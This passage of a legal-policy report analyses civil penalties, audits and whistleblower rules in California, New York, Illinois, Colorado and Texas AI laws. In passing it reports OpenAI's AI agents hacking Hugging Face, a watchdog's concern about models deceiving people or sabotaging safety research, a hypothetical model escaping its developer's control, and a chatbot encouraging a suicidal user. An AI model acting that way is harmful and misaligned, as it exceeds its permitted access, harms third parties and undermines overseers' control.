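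Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that it relied on disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates" and would formalize what leading developers already did. It wrote that without the law, competition could give companies a growing incentive to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The law makes it riskier to cut back secretly, but does much less to stop a company from openly publishing a weaker framework. It therefore protects the level of safety only as far as public criticism deters companies from weakening their frameworks.

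### The attorney general and whistleblowers

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, not victims, cities, rivals or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The attorney general therefore needs to learn of a breach, but companies hold much of the evidence. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

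Incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments are exempt from California's public records law, so the public generally can't find out whether a developer has filed one. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will send the Legislature and the governor an annual summary of incidents that omits company names.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a breach of the law or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who is punished can sue the company, separately from the $1 million penalty. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to, say, a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues,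 and to pay the employee's lawyer's fees if the employee wins.

These rules also apply to smaller frontier developers, so SB 53 can make them pay for retaliating against an employee who reveals a breach, but not for the breach itself.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed contractors, including many of the outside testers hired to attack a model. Winshell (2025) criticizes these limits in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a breach of SB 53. Their position is weaker if they report a danger that breaks no law, and a serious danger may well break no law because SB 53 leaves so much to each company's framework.

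### Allegations and enforcement in 2026

The first public allegation came in February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

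*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex did not, but OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on proxies. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world in completing tasks autonomously.

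The dispute shows how the penalty clause depends on the wording of a company's own framework. A court would first have to decide what OpenAI's sentence meant. It might read the ambiguity against OpenAI, which wrote the text and could have clarified it before the release. Or it might hesitate to penalize a company under an unclear rule, even one the company wrote itself. The good-faith defence could protect OpenAI from a penalty for stating that it had complied, but not for the missing safeguards if the court found that the framework required them.

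OpenAI explained its reading of the framework in the safety report it published with the model. If that explanation substantively changed the framework, rather than only clarifying what it already meant, OpenAI also had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and has since announced no action on the allegation. The lack of announced action doesn't show that OpenAI complied, because the office may have investigated privately or had other priorities. The same month, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

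Pressure over SB 53 grew after the Hugging Face hack. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear" whether any company was complying with the law. OpenAI, which had lobbied against it, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules could also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, concluded that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

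Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. He blames the hack on OpenAI's lack of safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes the accusation that OpenAI made AI agents without "the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users.

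That accusation would be hard to penalize under section 22757.15, because SB 53 contains no general duty to have adequate safeguards. To win a penalty under that section, Bonta would have to show that OpenAI's framework promised the missing safeguards, that OpenAI misled people about them, or that it should have reported the hack after all. Laws against unfair business practices don't depend on what a framework promises, so they may offer a more direct route to a penalty. As of early December 2026, no court had imposed a penalty under SB 53.

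A new California bill, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. Auditors would give the attorney general evidence more regularly than leaks and press reports do, but they could hold a company only to the promises in its framework unless the Legislature also set standards for the testing.

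## New York and Illinois: higher fines and outside audits

New York and Illinois have copied California's penalty clause with few changes. As in California, only large frontier developers risk a penalty. Both states raise the maximum from $1 million to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois also requires an annual outside audit and penalizes a developer that doesn't have one. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither state can impose these penalties yet.

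### What New York adds to California's model

*Section 1427 Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026) sets the $3 million maximum for each "subsequent violation" but doesn't define the term. If a developer breaks its framework in March and fails to report an incident in June, before any court has ruled on either, the attorney general could call the missed report a subsequent violation because it came later. The developer could reply that the higher maximum is meant for companies that break the law again after a court has found against them. The text slightly favours the attorney general, since it refers to violations and doesn't mention an earlier judgment.

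New York also requires a more detailed framework than California does. California requires a framework to describe only how a developer "approaches" ten topics. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which contains the amended law, requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same topics. A framework that promises only "appropriate evaluations" is therefore easier to challenge in New York. Failing to produce a "compliant document" is itself a breach, so the attorney general could bring that argument without having to prove that the developer's tests were inadequate. The law doesn't prescribe any test, so a detailed description of weak testing would probably comply.

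The 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident can start as soon as a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one occurred, even if it has not yet concluded that one did. If engineers know on Monday that a model escaped their control and that a patient died when a hospital's computers failed, the developer probably has to report by Thursday, even if it has planned a two-week investigation into the cause. It can correct the report later. The definition of an incident is the same as California's, so the faster deadline applies to the same narrow set of events.

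Section 1428 bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which lists the developer's names, offices, main owners and three contacts. The Department of Financial Services can charge $1,000 a day for a missing statement or uncorrected false information, but it must first give notice and hold a hearing.

The attorney general could seek up to $1 million under section 1427 on top of the daily charge, because section 1428 describes that charge as "in addition to any other penalty" and the statement is a document that the developer must send to the state. If the daily charge were the only penalty, developers could ignore the ban on unregistered models at little cost.

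Large developers also have to share the cost of running the scheme. If one doesn't pay, the department may levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could mean a penalty on top of the debt or just the debt itself, in which case late payment would cost nothing extra.

### Rules that can create new fineable duties

New York's department can add to the duties that carry fines without new legislation. The New York State Senate's *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows a new office within the department to adopt rules to implement the law and to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", such as providing information after an incident or sending frameworks to the office.

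If the office required developers to send an analysis of the causes within 60 days of every incident, a developer that sent nothing could owe up to $1 million for failing to transmit a document "required to be published or transmitted under this article". The penalty would probably apply even though the requirement came from a regulation, because the article gives the office the power to make such regulations.

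The power is much weaker for safety measures. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the governor raised the possibility of requiring safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The law does not require developers to have any particular safeguard, so a rule imposing one would go beyond implementing the law. Section 1429 mentions only reporting and publication as possible additions. A mandatory kill switch would most likely need new legislation.

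The office is still small, as it announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The split between the two authorities could slow enforcement. Only the attorney general can sue over a late or misleading incident report, but the reports go to the department's office, which only has to "consider" passing them on. Unlike the laws in California and Illinois, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own. Employees have to rely on section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which protects people who report illegal or dangerous conduct by any employer.

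### The ban that New York dropped

New York's Legislature passed a much stricter bill in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it that December on condition that the Legislature amend it to match California's law more closely, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repealed and replaced the whole text.

The table compares the current law with the bill as passed, which is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

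| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law from January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Breaches that the penalty covers | Any breach of section 1421, which contained all the safety duties | The four kinds in California's clause |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if it would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban |
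| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent such a risk | Whatever the framework promises |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such duty |
| Court order to stop a breach | Available under the bill | Not mentioned |
| Companies that risk a penalty | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Those with revenue over $500 million |

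Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model's act that would be a serious crime if a human committed it.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists three changes: the revenue threshold, the lower penalties and the later start. It doesn't mention the ban, the most important provision New York gave up.

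Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. The developer's framework allows the chief executive to release such a model if the benefits outweigh the risks. The chief executive decides that they do and releases it, and the company publishes the test results honestly. Under the current law, the company has probably done nothing that New York can penalize, because it followed its framework and told the truth. Under the June 2025 bill, the attorney general could have asked a court to penalize the release and to stop it. For a company that expected to earn billions from the model, the court order would have mattered more than the $10 million penalty.

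The ban would also have applied to some internal use, because the bill's definition of "deploy" included a developer's own use of a model, except to train, develop or evaluate models or to comply with the law. For example, using a dangerous model in the developer's finance department would have counted as deployment. Under the current law, only making a model available to others counts, though frameworks must cover the risks of internal use.

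The loss for safety testing is less obvious. The bill didn't order a list of tests either, but it required developers to write and implement a safety protocol that described "in detail the testing procedure" for finding unreasonable risks. The ban gave developers another reason to test, since they would have needed evidence that a powerful model's risk was reasonable before releasing it, and most of that evidence would have come from tests. A developer couldn't have escaped this incentive by promising less in its protocol.

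Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had a point about the ban. The bill didn't define an unreasonable risk, and a court would have had to judge the danger of an event that might never have happened, with experts on both sides. A cautious developer might have held back a useful model because it couldn't predict the ruling.

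But courts often apply standards of reasonableness, such as when they decide whether a manufacturer took enough care, and the vagueness would have caused trouble mainly in close cases. A company that released a model without safeguards, after its own tests had shown that the model could help kill thousands of people, could hardly have complained that the rule was unclear. The Legislature deleted the whole ban, but it could have kept it for cases like this, for instance by limiting it to risks that the developer's own tests had found.

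The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) discusses the ban under the heading "Strict Liability", which makes it sound harsher than it was. Strict liability usually means that a company pays for harm however careful it has been. This ban applied only if the risk was unreasonable, so a developer with good tests and safeguards would have had a strong defence.

*RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading published while the bill awaited the governor's decision, calls it "centrally a transparency bill". Most of its provisions did concern documents, so on that view the amendments changed less than the tenfold cut in penalties suggests. But New York also removed the two exceptions, the ban and the duty to have appropriate safeguards, which a developer could have violated even with all its documents in order.

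The definition of a reportable incident also became narrower. The June bill covered the theft or escape of model weights, the critical failure of a safety control, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. These events were reportable even if nobody was hurt, provided they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would very likely have qualified under the June bill, but whether it qualifies under the current definition is as doubtful in New York as in California.

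The final law is stricter than the bill in a few respects. It counts a risk as catastrophic if more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured, instead of 100 or more. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the law also drops language that counted harm caused by another person only if the developer's conduct was a "substantial factor" and the harm a "probable consequence". Unlike the bill, the law requires developers to send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state. These changes widen what developers must assess and report, but they aren't a substitute for a limit on what developers may release.

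### Illinois makes the audit a fineable duty

An early version of New York's bill also required an annual outside audit, but the Legislature had removed that requirement by June 2025. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, revived it in very similar words. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first law in the United States to require such audits of large AI developers.

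Section 25 of the Illinois act sets the same maximum penalties as New York and adds a fifth breach to California's four. The section expressly makes a large frontier developer liable for a penalty if it "fails to have a third party perform an independent audit of compliance". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* leaves this breach out of its list of penalties, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues include it in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

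Section 10(d)(1) requires that the auditor have access to "all materials reasonably necessary", but section 25 doesn't mention obstruction, and no separate penalty applies to a developer that withholds them. To fine the developer, the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the necessary documents is not the audit that subsection (d) requires. The argument is strong if the developer hides its safety test results, and weaker if it makes the work slow and awkward. The act lets a developer forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, and require the auditor to read everything on its premises, as long as this protects trade secrets, security or public safety.

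A bad audit result doesn't by itself lead to a penalty either. The act requires a developer to undergo the audit and publish the findings, but not to pass the audit or follow the auditor's recommendations. The findings may still lead to a penalty indirectly. If the report shows that the developer skipped a test it had promised, the attorney general has signed evidence, from someone with access to the company's files, that the developer broke its framework. California's attorney general receives no such reports.

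Some audit findings would not lead to a penalty. For example, a developer has to review its framework once a year, but section 25 doesn't cover that duty. If an auditor reported that the developer had skipped the review, Illinois could penalize the developer under that section only if it had committed to the review in its framework.

### Who audits, and what they look for

The developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Illinois doesn't license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment must not depend on the audit's result.

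The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear how far its ban on such interests goes. The ban plainly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer. An auditor that earns most of its income by testing the developer's models has just as strong a reason to be lenient, but it could argue that fees for a service are not a financial interest. The report must at least disclose any conflicts of interest among the auditor's staff.

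Latham & Watkins expect qualified auditors to be scarce at first. Financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. If only a few organisations qualify, a developer may find it hard to replace one that does poor work, and an auditor with few possible clients may not want to offend any of them.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and honest statements. If a company promises in its framework to spend only two hours testing a model for cyberattack abilities, the auditor can report full compliance as long as those two hours of testing took place. Nobody has to test the model again or judge whether the framework is good enough. The auditor must also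 assess the company's internal controls in detail, such as whether senior staff have the power to enforce the framework, and this may reveal that a company does little to enforce its framework.

The audit covers only part of the act, although some summaries describe it as covering compliance with the whole act. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in separate sections (15 and 20), so the audit doesn't directly cover either. An auditor who comes across a concealed incident might still mention it, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, but the act doesn't require the auditor to tell the state.

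Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. A developer that fails to do so can be fined directly for breaching the duty to publish and transmit documents. The developer may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but it must generally describe the kind of material removed and explain why.

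The attorney general doesn't automatically see the full report, and the developer may keep its permitted redactions even when asked for it. The early New York bill was stricter because it let a developer withhold from the authorities only what federal law required. In Illinois the attorney general may have to sue, or use general powers of investigation, to read the most important redacted passages. The developer must keep the full text for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so the evidence should still exist.

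### Which Illinois duties start in 2027

Section 99 of the Illinois act makes everything effective on 1 January 2027, and only the framework duty in section 10(a) and the audit duty in section 10(d) have a later date. Law firms disagree about the start dates, or at least summarize them in ways that could mislead. Latham & Watkins' comparison table gives January 2027 for disclosure and January 2028 for the framework and audit, but leaves out the other duties. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mentions "many substantive compliance obligations beginning in 2028".

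| Duty of a large frontier developer | Section | Applies from | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File a disclosure statement every year | 18 | January 2027 | Directly fineable, at $1,000 a day |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | 10(c) | January 2027 | Directly fineable |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments | 10(e) | January 2027 | Directly fineable |
| Make no misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework | 10(f) | January 2027 | Directly fineable |
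| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 15(c) | January 2027 | Directly fineable |
| Publish and follow a framework | 10(a) | January 2028 | Directly fineable |
| Have an independent audit every year | 10(d) | January 2028 | Directly fineable |
| Give the auditor access | 10(d)(1) | January 2028 | Indirectly fineable |
| Publish the audit report | 10(d)(4) | January 2028 | Directly fineable |

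If a company becomes a large frontier developer shortly before the start of 2028 or at any time after, the audit duty applies to it 90 days later. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

Incident reports in Illinois go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. This is a small improvement on New York's arrangement because the attorney general, who can sue over a late report, receives it directly.

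Because the penalty clause takes effect early, the act, read literally, could let Illinois penalize a developer in 2027 for breaking the framework it published for California. Section 25 penalizes a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the act defines a framework only as a set of documented protocols for catastrophic risk. Large developers already have one because California requires it.

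A court would probably reject this, since the Illinois duty to comply with a framework doesn't begin until 2028 and a penalty normally requires an existing duty. But the ban on misleading the public about one's framework has no delayed start date, so a developer that knowingly makes a false claim in 2027 about having followed its California framework already risks a penalty in Illinois.

Illinois will also let a developer comply with a designated federal standard instead of the state's own rules, provided the standard requires an equivalent audit. Breaking that standard would be "a violation of this Act", but section 25 doesn't list it among the violations that carry financial penalties. The attorney general's best argument for a penalty would be that the developer counts as compliant only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard, so the state duties and their penalties apply again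 once it stops doing so.

### One skipped test, three states

Suppose that in March 2028 a large frontier developer with annual revenue of $20 billion releases a new model in all three states. The company uses the same framework everywhere, which commits it to evaluating whether each new model can carry out cyberattacks on its own. It skips this evaluation to meet the launch date but lists it as complete in its transparency report.

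Each state could claim up to three violations. The table shows the maximum penalties if the company has no earlier violations and the courts accept every claim.

| Claim | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company broke its framework | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| It falsely claimed to have run the evaluation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Its transparency report was not compliant | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
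| Total | $3 million | $7 million | $7 million |

The three states together could seek up to $17 million, or 0.085% of the company's annual revenue. The actual total would probably be lower. A court may well refuse to penalize the same sentence as both a false statement and a noncompliant report, which would reduce the total to $10 million. If the courts also reserved the $3 million maximum for violations committed after an earlier judgment, the total would fall to $6 million.

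Nothing in the three laws prevents the penalties from adding up. Section 1424 in New York and section 30 in Illinois describe their duties as "cumulative" with duties under other laws, and neither gives credit for a penalty paid elsewhere. Each state also counts only violations of its own law, so a judgment in California would not turn the company's first violation in New York into a subsequent one. American law lets each state enforce its own rules, and the company owed a separate duty in each state, even if it could complain that all three are punishing it for a single decision.

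New York would have to show that the model was developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which is easy for a product people there use online. The three attorneys general would have to bring separate lawsuits unless they negotiated a joint settlement, as states often do with large companies. A settlement would probably cost the company less than the combined maximum fines.

The combined maximum would be much lower, at $3 million, if the company had admitted in its transparency report that the evaluation didn't take place, because each state could then bring only the claim about the framework. If the company had removed the evaluation from its framework before the release and published the change with a justification, it would probably owe nothing in any of the three states.

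In Illinois the company would also face an audit. An auditor who compared the framework with the test records should notice the missing evaluation and, if the deviation is material, would have to describe it in a report that the company must publish. If the company skipped the audit to avoid this, Illinois could seek up to another $3 million. Paying that penalty might not keep the records from scrutiny, because a missing audit is easy to notice and the attorney general would have every reason to ask why the company didn't want one.

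Under New York's June 2025 bill, the state could have sought $10 million for the skipped evaluation. Counting violations the same way, it could also have sought $30 million for the false report if the company knew it was false. It could also have asked a court to stop the release until the company ran the evaluation.

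## Colorado, Texas and chatbot laws: fines in everyday uses of AI

The penalty clauses in the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws apply only to large frontier developers. Other state laws cover everyday uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants or providing companionship to teenagers, and even a firm with ten employees can owe money under them. Colorado and Texas each have a general law of this kind, and California has one for companion chatbots.

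### Colorado dropped risk assessments before they began

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have required risk-management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews, according to Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026 and then replaced it. The governor signed the new act on 14 May 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

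Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the new act, does not require risk-management programmes, impact assessments, system testing or incident reports. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* also lists the act's governance requirements as "None" in a table comparing the two laws. The act therefore does not stop a Colorado employer from using a hiring tool that nobody has checked for bias, whereas New York City requires an audit of such tools.

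Colorado's act covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. It has no size threshold and applies to nonprofits too (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but exempt many small businesses. Colorado exempts many insurers and health-care companies from most of the act, except when they use AI to hire staff.

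The remaining duties concern information, records and human review:

- Developers must tell deployers what the system is for, what kinds of data trained it, what its known risks are, and how to use and monitor it.
- Deployers must tell people that they use such a system and, after an unfavourable decision, explain its role within 30 days.
- If the person asks, the deployer must explain how to correct wrong data and offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".
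- Both must keep records for at least three years.

Developers have to disclose only "known" risks. A developer that has never tested its hiring tool for bias may have nothing to disclose, while a competitor that tested and found bias must tell its customers. On its own, this rule discourages testing. Discrimination law encourages it, because section 6-1-1707 confirms that a developer can be liable for its share of unlawful discrimination and voids contracts that shift this liability to the customer.

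### What a breach costs in Colorado

Section 6-1-1706 makes every breach a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Each consumer or transaction involved counts as a separate violation, so an employer that failed to explain its decisions to 500 rejected applicants could owe up to $10 million. By comparison, California can seek at most $1 million when a developer breaks its own frontier AI framework once.

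The employer would probably owe nothing the first time. Until 2030, if the attorney general considers a cure possible, he must send a notice of violation and wait 60 days before suing. The employer could send the 500 explanations within those 60 days. This cure period makes the duties close to order-backed, although the employer receives a notice instead of an order.

The attorney general does not have to offer a cure period to a company that broke the act knowingly or repeatedly. The US Chamber of Commerce wants to narrow that exception. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) ask for rules that limit "knowing" and "repeated" to systemic or uncorrected breaches. That would be a large concession, since a company that deliberately withheld one explanation could then count on a cure period.

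The attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw correctly objects that this statement doesn't bind the attorney general later. But the attorney general's office may have little capacity to do more. The act gives the office $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the new work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### A lawsuit has postponed the penalties further

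Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 act, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The department argued that the act threatened national and economic security by promoting "ideological bias" (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then told the court that he did not intend to enforce the act or its replacement until he had finished making the rules for it (Proskauer, *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*).

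The resulting order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), dates from 27 April, before the new act passed, but it also covers any replacement law enacted in the same legislative session. xAI has 28 days after Weiser adopts the final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block the act while the case continues. The order bars Weiser from even investigating breaches that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

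Jenner & Block describe the agreement as one not to enforce the act against xAI, but the order bars enforcement for "alleged violations" without limiting this to one company. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) also reports a general pause.

The act will be in force from January 2027, but unless the court changes its order, companies will at first face no penalties for breaking it. Weiser has to adopt the rules by 1 January. If he does so on 31 December, xAI can wait until 28 January to request an injunction. If the court then took two months to refuse it, Weiser could penalize only breaches from about mid-April. He could not later penalize a company for failing to send an explanation due in February, because the order protects companies according to the date of the breach, not the date of the lawsuit.

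### Texas penalizes bad intentions

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (*H.B. No. 149*) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It sets both minimum and maximum penalties, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

| Violation | Minimum | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curable | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Uncurable | $80,000 | $200,000 |
| Continued | $2,000 a day | $40,000 a day |

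A company that continued a violation for a year could owe as much as $14.6 million. But before suing, the attorney general must send the company a notice and wait 60 days, even if it broke the law knowingly. He cannot sue if, within that time, the company cures the violation, documents how it did so and changes its internal policies to prevent another. If the company's written statement to him about these steps is untrue, the penalty is only $10,000 to $12,000.

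Most of the act's prohibitions for private companies depend on intent. A company may not develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime. It also may not develop or deploy one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under section 552.056(c), a disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group, does not by itself prove that intent. Two other bans apply only if the developer's "sole intent" was, for the first, to violate constitutional rights or, for the second, to produce child sexual abuse material or certain sexual deepfakes. An ordinary image generator that easily makes such pictures would escape the second of these bans, though not necessarily the EU's ban on intimate images.

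The main exception is a duty to tell patients when AI is used in their care. A clinic that forgets to do this violates the act.

Suppose a company releases a chatbot without testing how it responds to suicidal users, and the chatbot encourages one of them to die. The company has probably not violated the Texas act, because it was careless but did not aim to cause that result. Even a company that knew of the danger and did nothing could argue that it aimed to keep users talking, not to hurt them. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of the company's safeguards, but truthfully answering that it has none does not breach the act.

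Texas considered a different approach in an earlier bill, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709*, which defined algorithmic discrimination by its effect, as any condition in which a deployed system "creates an unlawful discrimination". The bill's author, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, also sponsored the final act and distinguished the act's approach from Colorado's, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*.

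An intent rule spares a small business from having to write assessments, guess what a regulator will consider adequate or pay for a failure it could not foresee. But the act's stated purpose is to protect people from "reasonably foreseeable risks", and an intent rule does that poorly because most foreseeable harm from AI comes from systems that nobody designed to be harmful.

### The Texas defence for companies that find their own violations

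Texas is often described as offering a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it takes certain steps, to firms that follow the risk-management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The defence in section 552.105(e) is both narrower and wider than that. A company is not liable if it discovers the violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from someone who believes there was a violation
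- testing, including red-teaming
- following a state agency's guidelines
- an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized risk framework

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* uses the term "self-discovery" for a company finding its own violation. Following a framework is not enough unless an internal review also found the violation, but a company that finds the violation through red-teaming does not need a framework.

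The defence does not require the company to fix what it found or tell anyone. Read literally, it might protect a company that learned of its violation from the attorney general's notice, since he is also a person "who believes a violation has occurred". A court would surely resist that reading, because nobody who received the notice that the act requires could then owe a penalty.

The defence also fits badly with the rest of the act, because a company rarely needs red-teaming to find out what it intended. The defence might help an employer whose engineer secretly built a discriminatory filter, or a clinic whose review found that patients had not received the required notice. It offers little benefit for ordinary safety failures, because the act doesn't penalize them.

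### California's chatbot law lets users sue

California took a third approach to suicidal users. Its *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, regulates companion chatbots, systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, as well as many video-game characters and voice assistants. It could well cover a general assistant that people also use for company. The duties fall on the operator, meaning anyone who makes the chatbot platform available in California, regardless of revenue.

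Under section 22602(b), an operator may not let its chatbot talk with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline, and the operator must publish details of the protocol. The law doesn't specify how well the protocol has to work or require anyone to test it. An earlier version of the bill required outside audits, but the Assembly removed that requirement, according to the analysis in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots*.

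From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, giving the number of crisis referrals in the previous year and describing their protocols. The report may contain "only" the listed information, which does not include deaths or failed referrals, so it is not incident reporting. An operator whose chatbot missed most warning signs would report few referrals, which could look reassuring.

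SB 243 contains no fine or civil penalty. Instead, section 22605 allows a person who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation "of this chapter" to sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The person can also recover reasonable lawyers' fees and ask for a court order. This right formally covers every duty in the law, including the annual report, but the requirement of an injury makes some duties much easier to enforce than others:

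| Duty | Section | Who could realistically sue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maintain a suicide protocol | 22602(b)(1) | A user harmed because there was none, and possibly the user's family |
| Reveal that the chatbot is not human, if users could be misled | 22602(a) | A user who came to harm by believing it was |
| Remind known minors every three hours to take a break | 22602(c)(2) | A minor harmed by long sessions, though the cause may be hard to prove |
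| Take reasonable measures to keep sexual images from known minors | 22602(c)(3) | A minor who received them |
| Publish details of the protocol | 22602(b)(2) | Almost nobody |
| Report to the state each year | 22603 | Almost nobody |

The hardest case is a protocol that exists but fails. The operator can argue that it maintained a protocol despite one missed warning. The user's lawyer would answer that a company does not "maintain" a protocol its chatbot regularly fails to follow. EU authorities face the same difficulty with a provider that has a procedure for reporting incidents but doesn't follow it.

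The $1,000 matters when many people suffer small injuries. If 100,000 teenagers could each prove an injury from one missing reminder, the operator would owe at least $100 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the law has drawn attention because it could lead to such large claims. The $1,000 hardly matters in a case about a death, because actual damages would be far higher.

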